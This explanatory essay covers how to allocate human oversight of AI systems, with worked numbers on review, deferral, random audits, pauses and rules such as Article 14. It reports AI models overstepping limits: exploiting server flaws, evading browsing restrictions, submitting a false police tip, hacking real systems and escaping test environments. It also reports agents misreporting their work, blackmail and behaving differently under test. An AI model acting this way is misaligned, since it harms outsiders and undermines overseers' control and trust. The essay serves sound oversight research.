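An obvious failure may make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent flaws that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive, though it fits the older research on complacency. If it holds up, an overseer alerted to a change by one obvious failure may relax again after the next success.

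The tasks were short, the flaws were planted, and some participants made less effort because nothing depended on the result. A professional with a reputation at stake would probably do better. Still, the experiment gives an f of about 39% for silent errors, which creates a problem for new model versions.

Suppose an old agent makes 100 errors per 1,000 tasks, 60 of them visible and 40 silent. A reviewer who fixes all the visible errors and 39% of the silent ones fixes about 76 and misses 24. A new version makes only 40 errors, but 35 are silent, so the same reviewer fixes about 19 and misses 21. The agent makes 60% fewer errors, but the number that get past the reviewer falls only from 24 to 21. Review also adds much less than before, even though users most need help with the errors that remain.

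### Tests that reached the live internet

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed several cases in which testing had not been kept separate from live use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude had used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that was supposed to require a fee or access token, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world effects to be minimal.

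In the best-known case, an AI model sent a false tip to the police. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July, it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in a form saying that it might have information about one of them.

Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, reports that Anthropic found out about the tip more than two months after it was submitted. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, 81 days after the submission. The police hadn't known about the tip because it had never reached them. When they looked, they found it in the site's records, labelled as spam.

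Conditions changed in one sense, since an exercise now had real consequences, but the model's behaviour may not have changed. Anthropic attributes most of the reported cases to "persistence", a tendency to work around a restriction when Claude cannot complete a task as given. A model can have this tendency all along and harm nobody in a sealed test, but it mattered here because the websites were live. An overseer waiting for the model to start behaving strangely would have noticed nothing.

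Four more serious incidents had come to light earlier. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes tests of hacking ability in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet.

Anthropic found three of these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of what the models had done. The search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Anthropic came across that set in August, while gathering material to share with METR, an independent evaluation group. The set contained a fourth incident, which dated from January.

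It then searched about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. At one minute per transcript, reviewing the 9.2 million would have taken one person about 77 years of full-time work. People could decide what to look for and what to do about the results, but there were too many transcripts for them to read.

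In late August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described an Anthropic program that watches for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The failures it covers can now be detected in moments rather than months. But it might well have missed the Philadelphia tip, because the model was supposed to be using web pages. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations after the October findings. This removes the dangerous condition, so an overseer has less to catch.

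### Failures in stable conditions

Many AI failures occur without any change in conditions. Wang and colleagues retell an example from *TheAgentCompany*, a simulated software company used to test agents, in which nothing in the company had changed. An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

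Wang and colleagues also examined 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together. The first error typically appeared 18% of the way through a run. In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained information contradicting the error before the run failed, but an agent acted on it in only 7 of those. A problem was flagged in 29 runs, but no response completely removed the error. The exact shares should be treated with some caution because a language model did the classification and the runs came from older systems working on test questions.

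Routine errors can look like success. In *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery* (2026), two agents spent 65.5 hours testing a set-up for simulated experiments. They ran into more than a dozen cases in which a signal of success referred to the wrong thing. One simulation ended normally after a fatal error in its input, and another program would have supplied the wrong database and reported it as verified. The researchers made it a rule to judge success by the finished product.

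Agents' reports about their own work can be just as unreliable. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Smyth and colleagues in which coding agents skipped files they were supposed to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, the agents reported a complete review or didn't disclose that they had skipped files. Wang and colleagues also cite a test by Kraishan in which agents flagged an explicit error from a tool 91% of the time but a plausible wrong value only 59% of the time.

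Other flaws date from training. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic attributes blackmail by some Claude models mainly to internet text that portrays AI as evil and intent on its own survival. Anthropic says that newer models no longer have the flaw. Such a flaw is present from a model's first day in use, but it may go unnoticed until a situation triggers it.

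Steady bias is even harder to detect by looking for change. Suppose a model that screens job applications has always rated one group of applicants slightly too low. CUSUM compares each reading with the normal average, which here already includes the bias. A count of reviewers' disagreements with the model would miss the bias too, if reviewers have disagreed at the same rate since the model was introduced. Even well-designed alarms of these kinds could run for years without going off. To find the bias, someone has to compare the ratings with a standard that doesn't come from the model's own past, much as researchers found the sepsis model's missed cases by comparing its scores with outcomes.

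This evidence undermines the assumption that an AI system can run without human oversight once conditions have settled. It doesn't show that failures in stable conditions do more total harm than failures after a change, because nobody has a representative count of either.

### How far the older evidence carries over

Much of the evidence for premise 2 comes from models that took a fixed list of inputs. That evidence applies poorly to agents that can read the news, and the near tie between AI forecasters and professionals at Metaculus suggests that it already supports the premise much less than it once did.

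However, agents can fail to use information they already have. In Wang and colleagues' failed runs, the agents usually had contrary evidence available. A human reviewer with no new information may still help by taking seriously the evidence the agents ignored, and another model could do the same. Wang and colleagues' classification suggests that an independent judge reading the evidence could have caught 74% of the failures, compared with 33% for human review, though nobody reran the tasks to check.

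Evidence about people's attention carries over better, because people have changed much less than the models. If anything, checking the work has become harder for them. The radiologists and bail judges in the older studies could do the job without the machine, whereas a user of a coding agent can now produce work they are unable to check. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, the less experienced programmers were not correspondingly less confident.

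General models also differ in how people can correct them. An airline had to refit its old forecasting model or adjust each forecast by hand. It can tell a language model in one sentence that the borders are closed, and that sentence can affect every later answer. Many of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed worked this way, and one called the file of standing instructions for the agent their most important asset. Oversight then means less correcting of outputs and more keeping the instructions accurate. In the four hacking incidents, the testers' statement that there was no internet access was false, and the models' own transcripts contained the evidence that could have corrected it.

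## How to divide oversight effort

Even if reviews are worth most when conditions have changed, an organisation can't send its reviewers only to the changed cases, because it doesn't know which ones they are. It has to choose cases based on a warning, a date or the model's confidence, or at random, and each of these methods picks some of the wrong cases.

### What a warning is worth

In the earlier example of 10,000 cases, the model is wrong on 5% of the 9,800 stable cases and 40% of the 200 changed ones. Suppose reviewers fix 30% of its errors in both groups, but wrongly change 0.5% of its correct outputs in stable cases and 2% in changed ones. By the value formula, their review adds about 10 correct outcomes per 1,000 stable cases and 108 per 1,000 changed ones.

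Suppose a program flags 80% of the changed cases and, by mistake, 10% of the stable ones. It flags 160 changed cases and 980 stable ones, so only 14% of the 1,140 flagged cases have changed.

| Cases that people review | Reviews | Net corrections | Net corrections per 1,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 122 | 12 |
| Random selection | 1,140 | 14 | 12 |
| Flagged | 1,140 | 27 | 24 |
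| Changed only (a perfect warning) | 200 | 22 | 108 |

Targeting doubles the return on each review, so it makes sense when reviewers are scarce. But it leaves most of the errors in place, because 457 of the model's 570 errors are in cases that the program doesn't flag. Nearly all of those are ordinary mistakes in stable conditions.

An organisation with few reviewers should mainly try to reduce false alarms. Halving them would raise the number of corrections per 1,000 reviews to 34, while catching every changed case would raise it only to 27. An organisation with plenty of reviewers should mainly try to catch more changed cases, because catching all of them would add about four corrections to the total, while halving false alarms would reduce the total by about five.

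Targeting matters even more if ordinary review does harm. If reviewers wrongly change 2% of correct outputs in all conditions, they would lose about 18 correct outcomes by reviewing everything, lose about 2 by reviewing 1,140 random cases, and gain about 13 by reviewing the flagged cases.

The advantage also disappears if a flag makes the careful reviewers suspicious enough to spoil 2% of correct outputs in the wrongly flagged cases instead of 0.5%. Their gain then falls from 27 to 13, slightly less than from random selection. Even without that suspicion, the advantage per hour can disappear if changed cases take longer to review. If a changed case takes fifteen minutes and a stable one takes one minute, the flagged cases take 56 hours and yield 0.49 corrections an hour, while the random cases take 24 hours and yield 0.57.

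These calculations assume that someone acts on the flag at once. The news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes a case in which acting took much longer than detection. On 20 September 2026, an AI agent in training at OpenAI used a gap in its network isolation to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to check three minutes later. Staff stopped the work two and a half hours later. Faster detection could have shortened the incident by 15 minutes at most, while a faster decision could have shortened it by more than two hours.

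### Escalating uncertain cases

A model can also select cases for review by its own uncertainty. The simplest rule passes a case to a person whenever the model's confidence is below a threshold. *Learning to defer* is a family of methods that also estimate how well the person would do. Write a_M(x) for the chance that the model is right on case x, a_P(x) for the chance that the person is right, and k for the cost of asking, as a fraction of the cost of an error. The case should go to the person when

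a_P(x) − k > a_M(x)

If k is 0.05, a person who is right in about 90% of such cases should get the ones where the model has less than an 85% chance of being right. A person who is right in about 60% should get only those where the model's chance is below 55%.

*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tested a method that learns such a rule as cases arrive. The researchers sorted people's labels for small photographs into three groups, treated each group as an expert, and added noise so that each expert knew only four of the ten kinds of picture. The comparison rule used the model's answer if the model was at least 50% confident and otherwise chose an available expert at random. The experts chosen by the learned rule were right substantially more often than those chosen by the comparison rule. The noise made the differences between experts unusually clear, so the advantage may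 be smaller among colleagues with similar training.

People's reliability also changes over time. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, note that most methods for deciding when to defer to a person treat that person's reliability as fixed, although people get tired and have biases. Their method predicts an expert's reliability from their recent record of right and wrong answers. They tested it on image classification, medical diagnosis and hate speech tasks, including cases where the expert's reliability shifted irregularly.

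A crisis can change the doctor's accuracy as well as the model's, which matters for the common view that human oversight adds most value when conditions change. Suppose that, based on past cases, a rule treats a doctor as right about 90% of a certain kind of case. The model has an 80% chance of being right, so the rule defers to the doctor. If exhaustion or an unfamiliar disease has lowered the doctor's accuracy to 70%, each of these deferrals makes a correct diagnosis 10 percentage points less likely than if the model had decided. A rule that is updated with the doctor's results can adapt, but only as fast as the hospital learns which diagnoses were correct.

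The model's side of the inequality may be harder to fix. The model's confidence depends only on its inputs, so the electricity model would escalate no more cases than usual on the morning of the factory fire. When a shift does show in the inputs, the model may escalate more cases at once than reviewers can handle, as happened to the robotaxi operators.

Escalation can instead depend on the stakes. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) describes software in which the designer specifies checkpoints where an AI agent must pause for human permission or clarification. A checkpoint before every payment triggers even if the agent is confidently wrong. It also produces many routine requests, which people may learn to approve without reading.

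People may need help deciding how to divide their effort. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which groups of psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for known weaknesses in the system or checking borderline marks. Some also preferred answers that were easy and enjoyable to mark, which is a poor guide to where the errors are. The researchers recorded how participants felt about these approaches, so the workshops don't show which one catches the most errors.

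### Extra review after a known change

Some changes, such as a new scanner or a new model version, happen on a date known in advance. An organisation can plan extra review from that date without relying on a detector.

The hard part is deciding when to stop the extra review. If a failure has probability r in each case, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. This equals 5% when r is about 3/n, so 300 cases without a serious failure are fairly good evidence that the rate is below 1%. Equally good evidence that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 cases without one. A department with 500 cases a week would review 300 in less than a week, but 30,000 would take 60 weeks. It therefore makes more sense to set the length of the extra review by number of cases than by date, and a few weeks of it can't rule out rare disasters.

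The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every failure they see. In the coding experiment described earlier, people fixed 39% of silent flaws. If reviewers recognise the same share of failures, 300 clean reviews show only that the failure rate is probably below 2.6%.

Extra review of this kind can't help with changes that nobody announces, such as a slow shift in who applies for loans. Reviewers can also miss announced changes if nobody tells them. A company that rents an AI model, for instance, may not hear that the supplier has updated it.

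### Random audits and inspection games

A random audit corrects few errors, but it can estimate how many the other checks miss. In the worked example, 200 random reviews gain only about two correct outcomes. If the organisation draws 200 cases that the program did not flag and has two experts examine each one thoroughly, they should find about 10 errors. That puts the error rate in unflagged cases at about 5%, give or take 1.6 percentage points, which can't be estimated by counting flagged cases. Such an audit might also have revealed the patients the sepsis model missed, who triggered no alert.

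Taking those 200 reviews out of the budget of 1,140 reduces the total gain from about 27 corrections to 25, which seems worth it to find out whether the warning works.

Audits have a second use when the party under inspection can respond to them. An epidemic doesn't time its peak to avoid an auditor, but a contractor might time careless work that way. Game theorists study such situations as *inspection games*. Suppose a company pays a contractor to check an AI system's outputs in batches. The contractor saves g by skipping a batch and loses L if the company finds out. If the company audits each batch with probability p, skipping one is worth

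(1 − p)·g − p·L

to the contractor on average. This is no longer positive once p reaches g/(g + L). If g is 1 and L is 19, the company needs to audit 5% of batches.

If the company instead audits every Monday's batches, it examines 20% of the work, four times as much as before. A contractor who knows the schedule works carefully on Mondays and skips the other four days, so 80% of the work goes unchecked. Auditing a random 5% takes less effort and deters skipping every day. If an audit detects only 30% of skipped batches, the company has to raise the random rate to about 17%, which is still below the Monday schedule's 20%.

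Audits deter skipping only if the contractor believes they will continue. A company that finds no skipped batches for a year may decide the audits are a waste of money and cut them, and a contractor who expects this will start skipping again. Suppose an audit costs 2 and finding a skipped batch saves 40. If the company audits only when it expects to gain by it, the contractor will end up skipping 5% of batches, the rate at which an audit just covers its cost. The company does better by committing in advance to an audit rate slightly above 5%, even though its audits will then usually find nothing.

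The same reasoning applies to someone who misuses an AI system and learns what sets off its alarms. They can stay just below the threshold, so cases that raise no alarm also need some chance of review. When the change comes from a pandemic or a new scanner, reviews on a regular schedule work about as well as random ones, unless the errors also follow a regular pattern. For example, Monday audits would miss mistakes that occur only at weekends.

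AI models are a less certain case. A model can cause the problem without fearing punishment or planning around a schedule, simply by behaving differently when a situation resembles a test. Randomising test dates does little about this. Auditing a sample of records from ordinary use works better. If the organisation draws the sample after the model has acted, the model can't tell from the situation which records people will read. But any harm has already happened by then, so audits suit actions that people can reverse.

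### Reserve staff and automatic pauses

A reserve consists of people with other jobs who can join the reviewers when the workload jumps. It can be small if many departments share it and their workloads jump for unrelated reasons. Suppose ten departments each need five extra reviewers on 2% of days. Separate reserves would take 50 people. If the bad days are independent, a shared reserve of ten would be too small on only about one day in 1,000.

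A pandemic or a faulty update can hit all ten departments on the same day, when the shared reserve covers only a fifth of what they need. Sharing therefore saves the most in ordinary trouble and the least in the upheavals that people usually have in mind. The two extra captains on Qantas flight 32 show how useful spare people can be, but one flight isn't enough to work out how many an organisation should pay for.

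Reserve staff also get out of practice. Having them do the random audits in quiet weeks keeps them familiar with the model's ordinary mistakes, but it doesn't prepare them for new kinds of failure.

An automatic pause gives existing staff more time to respond. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI can stop the output of a research job within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The stop works on the servers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into a program. If the central control system fails, output from research jobs on OpenAI's most advanced models stops too. When monitoring detects that a model in research has reached the internet, the system stops the job automatically and calls the security staff.

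Whether to pause before anyone has checked an alarm depends on how often alarms are real. Let q be the chance that an alarm is real, D the harm that a pause prevents if it is, and C the cost of a needless pause. Pausing is worthwhile on average when

q·D > (1 − q)·C

In the worked example, 14% of the cases the warning flags have really changed, so D has to be at least about six times C. A training run can probably meet this condition easily, since a needless pause wastes some computing time and an escape could harm outsiders. A car in the middle of a junction may not, because stopping there is itself harmful.

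Longer pauses are more disruptive, and a pause is most useful when people can use the time to investigate a problem and add safeguards. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI stopped some of its training after an incident in July, in which its models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. After the September incident, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. During that pause, it investigated the cause and added two independent layers of blocking.

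### Work on cases and work on the system

So far, the budget has gone to reviewing cases. It could also go to improving the model, monitoring it or deciding when to withdraw it. If an engineer lowers the model's error rate on the 9,800 stable cases from 5% to 4%, that removes 98 errors. Reviewers achieve about the same reduction by checking all of those cases, which takes 163 hours at a minute each. They have to repeat that work for the next 9,800 cases, while the engineer's improvement lasts until conditions change.

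Withdrawing the model can also prevent more errors than reviewing its output. On the 200 changed cases, review lowers the number of errors from 80 to about 58. Withdrawing the model would lower it to 50 if people working alone erred on 25% of these cases. But the organisation must first be sure that conditions have changed. If people decided all 1,140 flagged cases without the model and erred on 25% of them, they would make 24 fewer errors than the model on the changed cases but 196 more on the stable ones.

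An uncertain warning therefore justifies reviewing cases but not withdrawing the model. The reviewers' findings can then show whether withdrawal is justified, and that information may be far more valuable than the 27 corrections they make.

Gaube and colleagues similarly divide oversight into layers in their 2026 framework for effective oversight. In *real-time* oversight, people correct or stop single outputs. In *systemic* oversight, people watch performance across many cases, and may retrain or redesign the system. *Compliance* oversight enforces laws and contracts. An overseer who meets a problem too big for one layer passes it to another. In their hospital example, a clinical lead can suspend the AI tool for the kinds of scan affected by a problem and inform the supplier.

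Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down who was responsible for what exposed a risk that two overseers would each leave the work to the other. This shows that the template can reveal gaps in a plan, but it does not yet show that organisations using the template have fewer failures.

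A decision about a whole system can prevent errors that case review could only catch individually. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, reports that OpenAI called off the release after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty. Users therefore never had to catch that model's dishonest answers one at a time.

### What current rules require

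The best-known legal requirement for human oversight is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act. It covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring and medicine. Their makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively for as long as they are in use. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, also requires that overseers be able to interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, halt the system "in a safe state", and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

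Article 14 doesn't apply yet because the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems in July 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in technical standards and national arrangements for assessing systems, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. According to the Council of the European Union, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, confirms that the new schedule covers the part of the Act that contains Article 14.

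Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires continuous human oversight and adds no extra duties when conditions change. That fits the evidence of failures in stable conditions. But giving people the ability to override a system doesn't ensure that they use that ability well, and a company could technically comply with a reviewer who approves everything.

AI developers' own rules depend more on changes. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that companies' policies set times for testing models, such as during training and before and after deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to the public. A model moves to the next stage only after a safety review of the model and its safeguards.

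The reason for these reviews is that the same mistake can do much more damage once staff start using the model. In research the model works in isolation, but when staff use it, it can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. Before staff use begins, OpenAI tests how the model behaves and how easily people and programs can monitor it, partly by replaying records of real coding work. Before a public release, it runs further tests and re-examines the alarms raised during staff use. For the most capable models, outsiders also run some of the pre-release tests.

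A review between stages can't stop a failure that happens during a stage. The July break-out happened during a test in the research stage, before any review for staff use would have taken place. OpenAI therefore also continuously monitors all use of its most advanced models in research and by staff. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts the extra computing for this monitoring at 20% during development.

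Training is harder to divide into stages because the model changes a little at every step. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document the safety of any advanced reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally, the documentation would be a *safety case*, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and says rigorous arguments of this kind are hard to make for AI.

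| | When something changes | Continuously |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14 of the AI Act | No extra duty | People can interpret, override and stop the system while it is in use |
| OpenAI's rules of November 2026 | Safety review before staff use and before public release | Monitoring of its most advanced models in research and staff use |
| Gaube and colleagues' framework | Checks after particular events, if the organisation chooses them | Continuous or scheduled checks, as the organisation decides |

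None of the three rules specifies what share of ordinary cases people should audit at random, so an organisation could follow them all and still have no estimate of how many errors occur in cases that raise no alarm.
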